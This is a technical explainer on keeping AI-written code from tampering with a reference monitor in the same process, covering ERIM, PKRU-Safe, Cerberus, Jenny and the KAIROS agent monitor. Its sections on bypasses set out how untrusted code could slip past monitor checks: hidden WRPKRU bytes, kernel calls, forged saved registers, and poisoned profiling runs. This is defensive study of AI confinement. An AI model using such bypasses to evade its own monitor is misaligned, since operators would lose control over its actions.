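# Isolating untrusted AI-written code from a reference monitor in the same process

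## What a reference monitor needs, and why it would share a process with untrusted code

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks every security-relevant action a program takes, such as opening a file or contacting a server, and allows or refuses it according to a policy. The monitor usually runs where the program cannot interfere with it, such as inside the operating system. In-process isolation is a family of techniques for running the monitor and the untrusted code in one process, and so in the same memory, while preventing the code from accessing the monitor's part of that memory. This arrangement is attractive for AI agents (systems in which a language model calls tools in a loop until it reaches a goal) because they write short programs and run them immediately, often before anyone has read them.

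### Anderson's three requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the reference monitor for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those people wrote their own programs, so Anderson's panel planned for a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run arbitrary code. To defend against such a user, the system has to let each program reference other programs and data only in ways that an outside authority has approved.

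The mechanism that enforces this limit must be tamper-proof, must always run, and must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson gave a reason for each requirement. A mechanism that the user can alter protects nothing. If the mechanism doesn't check some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. And unless the mechanism is small, nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases. Trial attacks can't establish this either, because the state of the system is still unknown when testers find no hole.

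The HIS 635, a computer of the period, shows how a system can fail. Its hardware confined a user's program to its own region of memory. But the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

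### Why page permissions cannot separate two parts of a process

A process is a running program with its memory and open files. The operating system's kernel gives each process an address space, the set of memory addresses it can use, and divides that space into pages, typically of four kilobytes. A page table maps each page to physical memory and records whether the process may read it, write to it or execute instructions from it. The processor checks these permissions at every access. Because two processes have different page tables, neither can address the other's private memory. To affect anything outside its own memory, a process makes a system call. A special instruction switches the processor into a privileged mode, the kernel examines the request and carries it out, and control returns to the program.

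Page permissions apply to the whole process. When an instruction writes to a page, the processor checks whether the page is writable, not which function the instruction belongs to. If the monitor can write to the page that holds its policy, so can an untrusted function in the same process. The monitor could block access to its pages except while it runs, but that takes one system call to restore access and another to block it again. While access is restored, every thread in the process has it. The untrusted code can also make the system call that restores access.

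A shared address space thus puts tamper-proofness at risk. It also endangers the rule that the monitor always runs, because code can jump to any executable address, including one just past a check, or make a system call without going through the monitor. The requirement that the monitor be small is less affected. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2018) isolates a trusted component inside a process with memory protection keys, which are small numbers on pages that the processor compares with a register of the running thread. Its runtime library has 569 lines of code. The trusted computing base, everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, is much larger because it includes the hardware and the whole operating system kernel.

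Current agents often lack such separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source assistants that users run on their own machines and extend with third-party add-ons. All four processed incoming data and enforced file access control at the same privilege level.

### What separation costs

Putting the monitor in its own process would isolate it from the untrusted code, but every check would then require a switch between processes. The overhead of these switches is the main argument for sharing a process. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues measured it on an Intel processor, and *NanoZone* (2025) reports comparable figures for an Arm design.

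| Operation | Intel, cycles (Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues) | Arm, cycles (*NanoZone*) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function call | 8 | – |
| Switch of access rights inside one process | 69, including the call | 74 |
| Simple system call | 152 | 725 |
| Switch through the kernel or other privileged software | 6,050 | over 6,100 |

Whether this matters depends on how often the switch happens. Even at 6,050 cycles a switch, a program that calls its monitor a hundred times a second loses only about 0.02% of a 2.6 GHz core. But when Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues isolated the session keys of the web server NGINX, the server switched over a million times a second on one core. At 6,050 cycles each, a million switches need more than twice the cycles the core has in a second, while in-process switches need about 2%. In their tests, in-process switching reduced throughput by at most 4.8%, compared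 with up to 65% for kernel-managed page tables.

Operating system designers have drawn the same lesson. *ParaCell* (2026) moves a container's kernel and its programs into one address space because the paths that programs use most required page-table switches. *Akira* (2026) reports that isolated components communicate 2.0 to 3.3 times faster than in two designs based on virtualization or kernel entry. Part of that gain comes from skipping work that the kernel does after the switch, so it is not due to the switch alone. In *μFork* (2025), two processes that counted to 100,000 through a pipe took 419 milliseconds on CheriBSD, a conventional system, and 245 milliseconds on a single-address-space system. This modest gap reflects differences between the two operating systems as well as their memory layouts.

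Copying also adds overhead when the code has its own workspace. The prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) copies a 250-megabyte project directory so that it can undo a failed command, and the copying lengthened a package installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds.

Starting an isolated environment also takes time. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) restored 50 container snapshots of different sizes and fitted a line to the times, which gave 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 milliseconds per megabyte of memory. By this formula, a 32-megabyte snapshot, enough for four common data-analysis packages, takes about 0.42 seconds. The wait is longer if the machine has to fetch a container image first. In one test it was 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Preparing everything in advance is difficult because an agent chooses each step after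 it has the output of the last one. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

Startup time matters more for short jobs. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, traced a coding agent through 144 software tasks and found that starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of the total time. That figure covers one start per task, with images that averaged 3.5 gigabytes, so it is a poor guide for small snippets. Their timings of single tool calls are more useful. Reading or editing a file took under half a second, and a shell command took four to six seconds on average. A fresh start of 0.42 seconds would nearly double the time for the file operation and add about a tenth to the shell command.

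An operator can avoid repeated starts by keeping a container alive. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes some systems that run the tools for many simultaneous requests in one container, and others that give each request its own. Sharing a container saves time, but the operator then has to separate code from different requests by some other means. Compilers and test suites gain little from in-process isolation because they start their own processes anyway. In-process isolation is most useful for short pieces of code that call trusted functions very often.

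### The case for keeping the monitor outside

Some recent designs run the monitor outside the untrusted code's process. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and places the monitor on the host computer. A host program handles the agent's operations on the working directory, a proxy handles its network traffic, and a terminal carries the task in and the answer out. The monitor receives the same kinds of file and network events whether the agent calls a tool or runs a script it has just written.

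This placement gives what Hempel and colleagues call confinement, meaning that no effect leaves the machine unless the monitor releases it, however the agent behaves. The guarantee assumes that the agent has no other channel to the outside, and that the host, the isolation layer and the monitor work correctly. Anderson called for a small mechanism, but these assumptions cover quite a lot of software.

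Confinement does not determine which effects to release. An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page is a confused deputy, a component that uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Kairos releases an effect when the values that steer it come from trusted sources and its data is allowed to go to its destination. It refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. For the remaining effects, the monitor consults a second language model or a person. It can hold file changes in a staging layer, and some network requests at the proxy, while the agent continues working. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, this approach cut the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent still completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. With a strict version that refused every doubtful effect, the agent completed only 42.7%. These results measure how well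 the decision procedure works. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so the monitor connected to them through an adapter, and no attack in the benchmark had to cross the virtual machine's boundary.

The outside monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to a network request, which is negligible beside the seconds a language model takes to answer. On a 2.6 GHz processor, 1.9 milliseconds is about five million cycles. That delay is acceptable for an agent that accesses a few dozen files per step, but not for a program that uses a protected key a million times a second. For agents whose risky actions all go through files and the network, Kairos removes most of the reason to share a process.

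The monitor's position also limits what it can protect. It receives paths, destinations and contents, but not the function names and arguments that would explain them, which Hempel and colleagues call a semantic gap. It also doesn't control the virtual machine's own disk, which holds the agent's credentials. Code in the machine can read a key there, and the monitor can intervene only when the code tries to send something out. An operator who wants AI-written code to use a key without being able to read it needs a further boundary around the key, either another process or an isolated region within the same one. The operator can still keep the virtual machine around the whole system.

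### The attacker and the assets

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues make no assumptions about the untrusted component, and AI-written code calls for the same caution. Such code may try to read or write any address, jump into the middle of a trusted function, make system calls, start threads, or pass malformed arguments to the monitor. This caution applies whether the code comes from a manipulated model, a hostile programmer or an honest mistake. The defender trusts the processor, the kernel and the monitor's own code. Neither *ERIM* nor *KAIROS* covers leaks through indirect channels such as timing. That omission is serious in a shared process, because the attacker's code runs beside the secret.

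Three kinds of asset are at stake. For each, confidentiality (nobody unauthorised reads it) and integrity (nobody unauthorised changes it) protect against different harms.

| Asset | Harm if the code reads it | Harm if the code changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets, such as keys and access tokens | An attacker can act as the owner until someone revokes the secret | The program may encrypt data, or log in, with the attacker's credentials |
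| Policies | An attacker learns which actions will pass | The monitor permits what its operator forbade |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | An attacker obtains a copy of the model | The model behaves differently for every later user |

Secrets are the most common of these in agents. Pirch and colleagues note that the assistants they studied need keys for the language model and credentials for the user's accounts. A policy mainly needs integrity. Hempel and colleagues assume an attacker who already knows the policy, and a sound policy should still hold against such an attacker. Protecting only integrity also adds less overhead, since *ERIM* has a setting in which untrusted code can read the protected memory freely and needs a switch only to change it.

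Slow leaks threaten keys far more than model weights, because weights are much larger. A leak of 100 bytes a second would expose a 32-byte key almost at once, but it would need more than four years to copy a seven-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. A single successful write can damage either keys or weights, and if the monitor relies on a model to judge doubtful actions, changing that model's weights changes the monitor's verdicts.

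### Machine code, JavaScript and Python

The available defences depend on the form in which the code arrives. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, observed that a user with a full programming language has nearly all the tools needed for an attack, and that forcing the user through an interpreter removes many of them. The user can still probe the interpreter with nonsensical commands and parameters.

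Machine code runs directly on the processor and can contain any instruction an ordinary program may execute, including system calls and the instruction that changes a thread's protection-key rights. The defender has to restrict it with hardware, or inspect or rewrite it before it runs.

JavaScript arrives as text and cannot name a raw memory address. An engine translates it, usually compiling the busiest parts to machine code while the program runs to make it faster. The language itself provides a boundary as long as the engine and its compiler are correct, so both join the trusted computing base. Run-time compilation also makes inspection harder, because new machine code keeps appearing. *ERIM*'s design can scan this code before it first runs if no page is writable and executable at the same time, but the prototype did not include this scan.

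Python also arrives as text, and its standard interpreter executes it step by step. Ordinary Python has no raw addresses either, but the standard library includes a module that calls compiled code directly, and many popular packages consist largely of compiled code. A flaw in one of these packages bypasses the language's protection, yet such packages are hard to leave out. Sivaraman and colleagues grouped scripts from public sources and from language models by the packages they import, and 82% of the requests they plotted fell into a group built around NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn, all of which depend on compiled code. Their collection leans towards data analysis, where an interpreter without compiled packages would be of little use. Such an interpreter suits short scripts that mostly call functions the host program supplies.

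## ERIM: protection keys, call gates and inspection of machine code

With memory protection keys, a thread can open the monitor's pages to itself alone with one fast instruction, whereas changing page permissions takes system calls and opens the pages to every thread. Untrusted code can run that instruction too. ERIM (Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al.) therefore adds call gates and inspects machine code so that untrusted code cannot use the instruction to gain access to the monitor's memory.

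### Keys and the PKRU register

Each page-table entry on a recent 64-bit x86 processor has four bits for the page's protection key, a number from 0 to 15. Pages with the same key form a protection domain. New pages have key 0. On Linux, a program makes one system call to reserve another key and a second to assign that key to a range of pages. It makes these calls only when it sets up the domain.

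PKRU holds the running thread's rights to all sixteen domains. It has 32 bits, two for each key. In the layout that Intel defines in its processor manual, bit 2*i* is the access-disable bit for key *i*, and bit 2*i* + 1 is the write-disable bit. When a program reads or writes an address, the processor takes these steps:

1. It finds the page-table entry for the address and checks the ordinary page permissions.
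2. It reads the protection key from the same entry.
3. It looks up the two bits for that key in PKRU.
4. If the access-disable bit is 1, it refuses the access. If only the write-disable bit is 1, it refuses writes and allows reads.

When the hardware blocks an access, it raises a page fault, and Linux sends the program a signal that normally ends it. Protection keys can only remove access rights, so no value of PKRU makes a read-only page writable. The hardware does the whole check, which adds no overhead to the program's ordinary work.

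If the monitor's memory has key 1 and all other memory in the process has key 0, the two lowest bits of PKRU control access to the ordinary memory, and the next two control access to the monitor's memory.

| PKRU value | Lowest four bits | Ordinary memory (key 0) | Monitor's memory (key 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x4 | 0100 | read and write | no access |
| 0x8 | 1000 | read and write | read only |
| 0x0 | 0000 | read and write | read and write |

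The remaining 28 bits are zero in all three values, which leaves keys 2 to 15 open. This is harmless as long as no page has one of those keys. Linux is stricter and starts a program with access to key 0 only, the value 0x55555554. Wasmtime, a runtime for the portable WebAssembly format, uses the same encoding. Its source code defines 0 as the value that opens every domain and 32 one bits as the value that closes them all.

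The value 0x8 suits policies, which mainly need integrity, but secrets need 0x4. With 0x8, the rest of the program can look up a rule without a domain switch. Using it in ERIM requires changing one constant, the value that the call gate writes when it returns control. The monitor must still make the binding decision itself, because untrusted code can ignore a rule it has looked up.

Each processor core has its own PKRU, and the kernel saves and restores the register when it switches threads. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys* therefore calls the register "inherently thread-local". While one thread is inside the monitor with the domain open, the domain stays closed to the other threads.

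The two bits control only data accesses, and the page table determines whether a page can be executed. *libmpk* (2018) explains that Linux uses this property when a program asks for memory that it can execute but not read. The kernel gives those pages a key that denies reads and writes. Untrusted code can therefore jump to any address in the monitor's code, even when PKRU denies it all access to the monitor's data, so the monitor needs some other way to control where execution enters its code.

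### Why the keys need help

The WRPKRU instruction changes the access rights by copying the processor register eax into PKRU. It is unprivileged, so a program can run it without entering the kernel. This makes switches fast, but it also lets hostile code run WRPKRU and open every domain.

According to *Unlimited Lives* (2022), Intel processors have had protection keys since Skylake and AMD processors since Zen 3. The paper concludes that the keys do not isolate anything securely unless another mechanism limits which code can write to the PKRU register. Control-flow integrity, a compiler technique that restricts jumps to the targets the programmer intended, could serve as that mechanism, but it slows the untrusted code down and requires the defender to compile or transform it. ERIM instead inspects the machine code, which can come from any source, and assumes that an attacker can make the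 program jump anywhere.

ERIM maintains two invariants:

- While untrusted code runs, the monitor's memory stays closed.
- The monitor's memory opens only in one step with a jump to a designated entry point of the monitor, and it closes when the monitor returns control. This prevents untrusted code from entering a monitor function halfway, for example just after a check, with the memory open.

These guarantees depend on several assumptions besides a correct kernel and processor. No page may be writable and executable at the same time. The list of entry points must be correct, and ERIM's library must start before any other code in the process. The monitor must be free of memory errors, and it must never call untrusted code while its memory is open.

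### The call gate

A call gate is the only route into the monitor. The table shows ERIM's gate with the PKRU values from the example above.

| Step | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `xor ecx, ecx` and `xor edx, edx` | Sets both registers to zero, because WRPKRU faults otherwise |
| 2 | `mov eax, 0x0` | Loads the value that opens key 1 |
| 3 | `WRPKRU` | Opens the monitor's memory |
| 4 | The monitor's entry point | Runs the requested function |
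| 5 | `xor ecx, ecx` and `xor edx, edx` | Sets the registers to zero again |
| 6 | `mov eax, 0x4` | Loads the value that closes key 1 |
| 7 | `WRPKRU` | Closes the monitor's memory |
| 8 | `cmp eax, 0x4` | Compares the value just written with the closing value |
| 9 | `je`, followed by an exit system call | Returns to the untrusted code if the values match, and ends the program if they don't |

The comparison in step 8 guards against execution reaching step 7 without passing through step 6, which loads the expected value. If untrusted code puts 0x0 in eax and jumps directly to step 7, WRPKRU opens the monitor's memory, but the comparison then fails and the program ends before the untrusted code regains control.

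Jumping to the other places doesn't help the untrusted code either. A jump to step 3 leads to the monitor's entry point, and from step 8 onwards no instruction changes any access rights. The keys can't prevent a jump into the middle of the monitor's functions, but PKRU still contains 0x4 after such a jump, so the first access to protected memory causes a fault.

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues kept the gate short to make it fast, which leaves some work to the monitor. The gate passes no arguments, so the two sides exchange them through a buffer in ordinary memory. Another thread could change that buffer after the monitor has checked it, so a careful monitor copies the arguments into its own memory before checking them. The gate also doesn't clear the processor's registers, so a monitor that has used a secret key must erase any trace of it before returning.

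In a program with several threads, the monitor also needs a private stack for each thread inside its protected memory. The stack is where functions store their local variables and return addresses. If the monitor used the ordinary stack, another thread could read the monitor's variables or change a return address while the domain was open.

### Searching machine code for WRPKRU

Call gates protect the monitor only if the process contains no other usable WRPKRU. Before a page can execute, ERIM scans it for the instruction's three bytes, 0F 01 EF, including sequences that begin on one page and end on the next. It accepts an occurrence only if one of the monitor's entry points follows immediately, as after step 3, or if exactly the check in steps 8 and 9 follows, as after step 7.

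The scan has to cover every byte position because x86 instructions vary in length and can start at any address. The processor decodes whatever bytes it jumps to, so a jump into the middle of one instruction can run a different one. Two harmless adjacent instructions can therefore contain an unintended WRPKRU, which is encoded as 0F 01 EF. This happens, for example, when the first instruction ends with the byte 0F and the second consists of 01 EF.

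| Version | Instructions | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `mov eax, 0x0F000000`; `add edi, ebp` | B8 00 00 00 **0F** · **01 EF** |
| Rewritten | `mov eax, 0x0F000000`; `nop`; `add edi, ebp` | B8 00 00 00 0F · 90 · 01 EF |

The added `nop` instruction only separates the bytes. Its byte, 90, does not appear in WRPKRU, so it cannot create a new occurrence of WRPKRU.

The sequence can also lie inside a single instruction, usually in a constant. For example, an instruction that adds 0x00EF010F to the register ebx contains the sequence, because x86 stores the lowest byte of a constant first. A rewriter can replace it with two instructions that add 0x00EF0100 and then 0x0F, which leaves the same number in ebx. In other cases it changes the instruction's register, or moves code to change the distance in a jump. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues argue that their rules cover every case.

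A second instruction, XRSTOR, can also write PKRU. It reloads processor state that a program saved earlier, including PKRU if bit 9 of eax is 1. ERIM accepts an XRSTOR only if the instructions after it test that bit and end the program when it is 1. The ERIM paper identifies only one ordinary Linux program that uses XRSTOR, the dynamic linker, which loads shared libraries. The linker never restores PKRU this way, so the added test does not affect it.

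### How often the bytes occur by accident

The inspection would reject too much ordinary software to be practical if many programs contained the WRPKRU byte sequence. *Techniques to Protect Confidentiality and Integrity of Persistent and In-Memory Data* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, 2018) counted occurrences of the sequence in the programs and libraries of several Linux distributions.

| Distribution | Files | Files with the sequence | Occurrences in executable memory | Of these, in actual code |
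|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 8 | 61,364 | 182 | 301 | 69 |
| Ubuntu 14.04 | 69,830 | 224 | 458 | 76 |
| Ubuntu 16.04 | 79,169 | 219 | 273 | 101 |
| Hardened Gentoo | 10,212 | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| Hardened Gentoo, data kept separate | 10,212 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Debian and Ubuntu, about one file in 300 contained the sequence. Three quarters of the occurrences were in constant data that the linker had placed on executable pages. A linker that puts such data on separate pages removes these occurrences without changing any code, as the last row shows. A standard tool could decode the instructions around 212 of the 246 occurrences in actual code. The rewriting rules could remove all 212, of which 115 spanned two instructions and 97 lay within one.

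Accidental occurrences of XRSTOR are more likely than those of WRPKRU because XRSTOR has 24 possible encodings. In random bytes, one of them would appear about every 700,000 positions, compared with one in 16.8 million for WRPKRU. For their final count, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues searched 204,370 binaries from five distributions for both instructions and found 1,213 occurrences in code. Their tool decoded 1,023 of these, and the rewriter removed them all. The other 190 would have to be rewritten while the program runs, when the addresses it jumps to show where its instructions begin. The design includes this step, but the prototype did not.

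These counts show that accidental sequences are rare. They are weaker evidence that the rewritten programs still work, because the researchers did not know which inputs would make each program reach the changed instructions. They ran only two small programs they had written to contain similar cases. The problem is smaller for AI-written source code, because the operator compiles it and can build the rewriting into the compiler.

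### Pages that become executable later

ERIM must also inspect machine code created after startup, or untrusted code could bypass the initial inspection. Creating new machine code requires a system call that either allocates an executable page or makes an existing page executable. ERIM intercepts these calls and allows them only from the monitor. A call came from untrusted code if PKRU blocks access to the monitor's memory when the call is made. In that case, the monitor inspects the page and then makes it executable for the untrusted code.

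The main prototype intercepts these calls with a 77-line kernel module and 26 further lines in the kernel. Another version runs on unmodified Linux and uses a separate process to examine the calls, which makes each one about ten times slower. Most programs make few such calls, so this hardly slows them. The interception covers only one use of the kernel, and untrusted code can also get around the keys through other system calls or the processor's hardware breakpoints unless the defender controls them.

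ERIM can postpone the inspection until the program first tries to execute a page. Until then, it maps the page as read-only and marks it as awaiting inspection. The attempt to execute the page causes a fault, and the monitor then scans the page and makes it executable if it finds nothing unsafe. Each page needs only one scan, which takes 3.5 to 6.2 microseconds. The largest program tested, with 3,918 pages, took 17.7 milliseconds to scan.

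A just-in-time compiler, such as a JavaScript engine's, produces new pages of code as a script runs. In ERIM's design, each new page causes a fault and a scan, but the prototype doesn't implement this, so the experiments don't measure its overhead. Vahldiek-Oberwagner suggests that the compiler could signal when each page is finished, which would avoid some of the faults.

A compiler not designed for ERIM may emit a forbidden sequence, and the inspection then ends the program. An attacker can cause this deliberately by putting the sequence in a constant, because compilers often copy constants from a script into its machine code. The attacker gains no access to the monitor, but a crash in a shared process interrupts every user's work. If the compiler applies ERIM's rewriting rules as it generates code, the sequence never appears and the program keeps running.

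### What the switches cost

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues first timed a function that adds a constant to a number, with and without a switch into the protected domain. The switch added 55 to 80 cycles, depending on how the program called the function. In larger programs, the average per switch ranged from 11 to 260 cycles. The processor cannot move memory accesses across a WRPKRU instruction, so the delay depends on how much other work is in progress. When switches are rare, the gate's instructions also drop out of the processor's cache, which makes each switch slower but adds little to the total running time.

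The main test put NGINX's session keys and the encryption functions that use them in the protected domain. A single NGINX process on one core served the same file repeatedly to 300 simulated clients. The server lost 4.2% of its throughput with empty files, when it switched domains 1.34 million times a second, and 4.8% with one-kilobyte files, the worst result. The loss fell to 2.7% with 32-kilobyte files. Files of 64 kilobytes or more caused no loss, because the network became the bottleneck and the processor had spare capacity. With three NGINX processes, the worst loss was 5.5%.

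Serving one file repeatedly is an extreme case, since the server does almost nothing else. In a more realistic test with 15,520 Wikipedia pages, throughput fell 2.7%, from 22,415 to 21,802 requests a second.

They also compared ERIM on NGINX with three other ways of isolating the keys:

- *Software fault isolation (SFI)* adds a check to the memory accesses of the untrusted code. This version used MPX, an Intel extension for checking address ranges.
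- *VT-x*, Intel's hardware support for virtual machines, lets a process switch between two sets of page tables with one instruction.
- *Light-weight contexts* also give each part of the process its own page tables, but the kernel performs the switch.

| Technique | Loss of NGINX throughput | Loss with ERIM in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| SFI with MPX | 15–30% | at most 3.5% |
| VT-x | 7–15% | 2.1–5.3% (emulated) |
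| Light-weight contexts | 20–65% | at most 5% (emulated) |

The first row omits large files because the network was the bottleneck for them. The ERIM figures in the comparisons with VT-x and light-weight contexts come from an emulation, because the operating systems in those tests did not support protection keys. The emulation replaced WRPKRU with ordinary instructions that take about as long. On a separate set of benchmarks, its results were within two percentage points of those with the real instruction, so its error is small compared with the gap to light-weight contexts. The gap to VT-x is narrower, but a direct timing supports it. A call with a VT-x switch took 332 cycles, compared with 69 for ERIM.

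The comparison with SFI depends more on the program. SFI slows untrusted code the whole time it runs, while ERIM adds a delay only at each switch. On NGINX, ERIM's overhead was at most 0.44% for every 100,000 switches a second. At that overhead per switch, it would take over three million switches a second to reach the lowest loss measured with MPX. SFI would better suit a program that spends little time in untrusted code but switches constantly. The test favored SFI in one respect, because it left out the control-flow integrity that SFI needs to stop hostile code from jumping past the checks.

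Another experiment put Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, in the trusted domain and treated the database library SQLite as untrusted. This resembles a language runtime that has to protect itself from compiled packages. SQLite could read the memory of Node.js but not change it. Across 32 database tests, overhead averaged 4.3%. Overhead stayed below 6.7% in every test with up to a million switches a second, and reached 15.4% in one with eight million. When SQLite was compiled to WebAssembly instead, which confines it with checks in the code, the same high-switching tests ran 81 to 193% slower than with unprotected SQLite. That result reflects the WebAssembly compilers of the time.

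ERIM slows programs substantially above a few million switches a second. One test used it to protect the tables of code-pointer integrity, a defence that checks every change to a pointer that leads to code. Each change required a switch. The slowdown was small on most benchmark programs, but one program switched 89 million times a second and took 144% longer than with the original, weakly protected version of the defence. A monitor that checks an agent's tool calls, or even every file access, switches far less often.

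### Sorting a program's data with PKRU-Safe

ERIM protects whatever the programmer places in the monitor's domain, but it doesn't help the programmer decide what belongs there. The choice is easy for a single cryptographic key. It is harder in a large program, where thousands of data structures pass between trusted and untrusted parts, and a wrong choice either exposes private data or crashes the program. Even in NGINX's cryptographic library, ERIM required changes to about 117 lines, including 25 places that allocate memory.

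*PKRU-Safe* (Kirth, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) automated this sorting for Rust programs that call C and C++ libraries. Rust prevents most memory errors, while C and C++ are less safe. The Rust code can access all memory, but the library can access only a shared pool. Call gates block access to the private pool when Rust code calls the library, and restore the earlier rights when the call returns. If the library calls back into Rust, another gate allows access to the private pool during that call.

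The sorting works by allocation site, meaning a place in the source code where the program requests memory:

1. The developer marks the libraries that the program should not trust.
2. The compiler builds a test version in which all data from the Rust code is in the private pool, and gives each allocation site a number.
3. The developer runs this version on typical inputs. Whenever the library touches private data, a fault occurs. A handler records the site that allocated the data, opens the pool for that single instruction and lets the program continue.
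4. The compiler builds the final version. The recorded sites now allocate from the shared pool, and all other sites stay private.

Kirth and colleagues had tried to predict which data would be shared from the source code alone. Some analyses missed data that the library needed, others would have shared data from unrelated parts of the program, and others ran out of memory on a machine with 192 gigabytes.

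The method was tested on Servo, a web browser with about two million lines of Rust including its dependencies. Servo's JavaScript engine, SpiderMonkey, is written in C and C++ and was treated as untrusted. Only 274 of the 12,088 allocation sites, about 2.3%, had to move to the shared pool. The test runs covered roughly 30% of Servo's code. If the engine needs private data along a path that the tests missed, the final program crashes instead of exposing the data.

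The browser's speed depended on how often it switched. The average slowdown was at most 3.3% on three of four benchmark suites and 11.6% on the fourth, Dromaeo. A slower memory allocator caused about half of Dromaeo's slowdown. The part of Dromaeo that slowed down most repeatedly reads and changes the contents of a web page from JavaScript. It caused 734 million switches and ran 31% slower. Independent reviewers reproduced the results on two other Intel processors, according to sysartifacts' *PKRU-Safe*, a record of the review.

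To test security, Kirth and colleagues put a secret value in Servo's private memory and attacked it through a known flaw in SpiderMonkey. The attack changed the value in the unprotected browser, but with PKRU-Safe the attempt caused a fault and the browser crashed with the value intact. This is only one attack on one target, but it is the kind the design should stop, because the flaw lets an attacker read and write any memory the engine can use.

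PKRU-Safe assumes that the library has flaws but is not malicious. It does not search for stray WRPKRU instructions, and relies on control-flow integrity to keep an attacker from reaching them. It protects only dynamically allocated data, not data on the stack. For machine code from a stranger or a model, it would also need ERIM's inspection. Kirth and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to combining their method with systems like ERIM.

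The test runs in step 3 must also be free of hostile code. If AI-written code tried to read the monitor's keys during those runs, the handler would record the attempt as a legitimate need, and the final version would place the keys in shared memory. An operator would have to run only reviewed scripts at this stage and check that no site on the shared list allocates secrets or policies. Even with a correct list, untrusted code can change anything in the shared pool, so the monitor must treat all data it reads from there as untrusted input.

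## Cerberus: keeping system calls from undoing the protection

ERIM's call gates and inspection prevent untrusted code from opening the monitor's memory with its own instructions. But the code can still make system calls that act on that memory, and the kernel carries them out with the rights of the whole process. A sandbox built on protection keys therefore has to check system calls too, without slowing down every file access. *You Shall Not (by)Pass! Practical, Secure, and Fast PKU-based Sandboxing* (Voulimeneas, Vinck and colleagues, 2022) presents Cerberus for this purpose. In Cerberus, a separate process checks a short list of dangerous calls, and most others run directly.

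### How the kernel becomes a confused deputy

The kernel records which memory and open files belong to each process, but not which parts of a process are untrusted. When a thread asks the kernel to remove a page, the kernel checks that the request is valid for the process and carries it out, regardless of which function made the call. Untrusted code can therefore use the kernel to do what the processor would block, which makes the kernel a confused deputy.

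The kernel respects PKRU for many system calls. For example, a call to write a buffer to a file fails if the thread's PKRU value blocks access to the buffer. Other calls skip this check. Some of them exist for debuggers, which need access to all of a program's memory, and others manage whole pages without accessing their contents. *PKU Pitfalls* (Connor, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) showed that untrusted code could use such gaps to bypass existing protection-key sandboxes, and that closing them with a separate tracing process slowed programs considerably.

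The known weaknesses fall into a few classes, and each has a repair.

| Weakness | How it undermines the keys | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that ignore the keys | Some interfaces read or write a process's memory without checking PKRU | Refuse these calls when they concern the monitor's memory, and block the special file that mirrors the process's memory |
| Memory-mapping calls | The kernel changes, moves or empties the monitor's pages at the request of untrusted code | Permit such changes only if PKRU shows that the monitor made the call |
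| Code that changes after inspection | A page passes the scan, and then its contents or its neighbours change | Allow no writable file or second writable mapping behind an executable page, and scan page boundaries again after a move |
| Saved registers | After a signal, the kernel restores PKRU from a copy in memory | Keep the copy where untrusted code cannot write |
| Arguments that change between check and use | Another thread replaces an argument after the monitor has approved it | Copy the argument into protected memory and use only the copy |
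| Races between threads | One thread changes a page while the monitor scans it | Make the page neither writable nor executable during the scan, and hold back calls that could change it |
| Process-wide settings | A setting makes the kernel give the monitor false answers | Refuse changes to such settings from untrusted code |

*Hodor* (Hedayati, Gravani and colleagues, 2019) had already addressed the memory-mapping calls. It isolates fast network and storage libraries from the programs that use them. Its loader gives the kernel the addresses of each protected library. When a later call would change those pages, the kernel uses PKRU to identify the caller, as ERIM does, and blocks the call if it came from outside the library.

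Signals are harder to secure. The kernel uses signals to interrupt a thread, for instance when a timer expires. It saves the thread's registers, including PKRU, in memory and runs a handler function. When the handler finishes, the kernel restores the registers from the saved copy. If untrusted code can alter that copy, it can give the thread access rights it never had. Inspecting the machine code doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't use a WRPKRU instruction.

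Hodor's kernel delays a signal until the thread leaves the protected library, so a handler never runs in the middle of trusted work. This doesn't protect the copy of the registers that the kernel saves when it delivers a signal. *Jenny* (Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues, 2022) puts that copy on a stack that only the monitor can access. This required changing 33 lines of the kernel, because Linux gives up access to the protected pages before it saves the registers. All signals then go to one handler in the monitor, which passes them on without revealing the saved registers. Cerberus leaves this weakness open. Voulimeneas and colleagues consider it only a gap in their prototype, since a tracing process can intercept, delay or refuse signals.

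Jenny also protects the arguments of system calls. Its monitor copies text such as a file name into protected memory before checking it, a precaution that arguments passed through ERIM's call gate also need. The monitor must first confirm that the caller had the right to read the original. Otherwise it would become a confused deputy itself, because it can read everything. When it makes the approved call, it lowers PKRU to the caller's rights so that the kernel applies the caller's limits rather than the monitor's.

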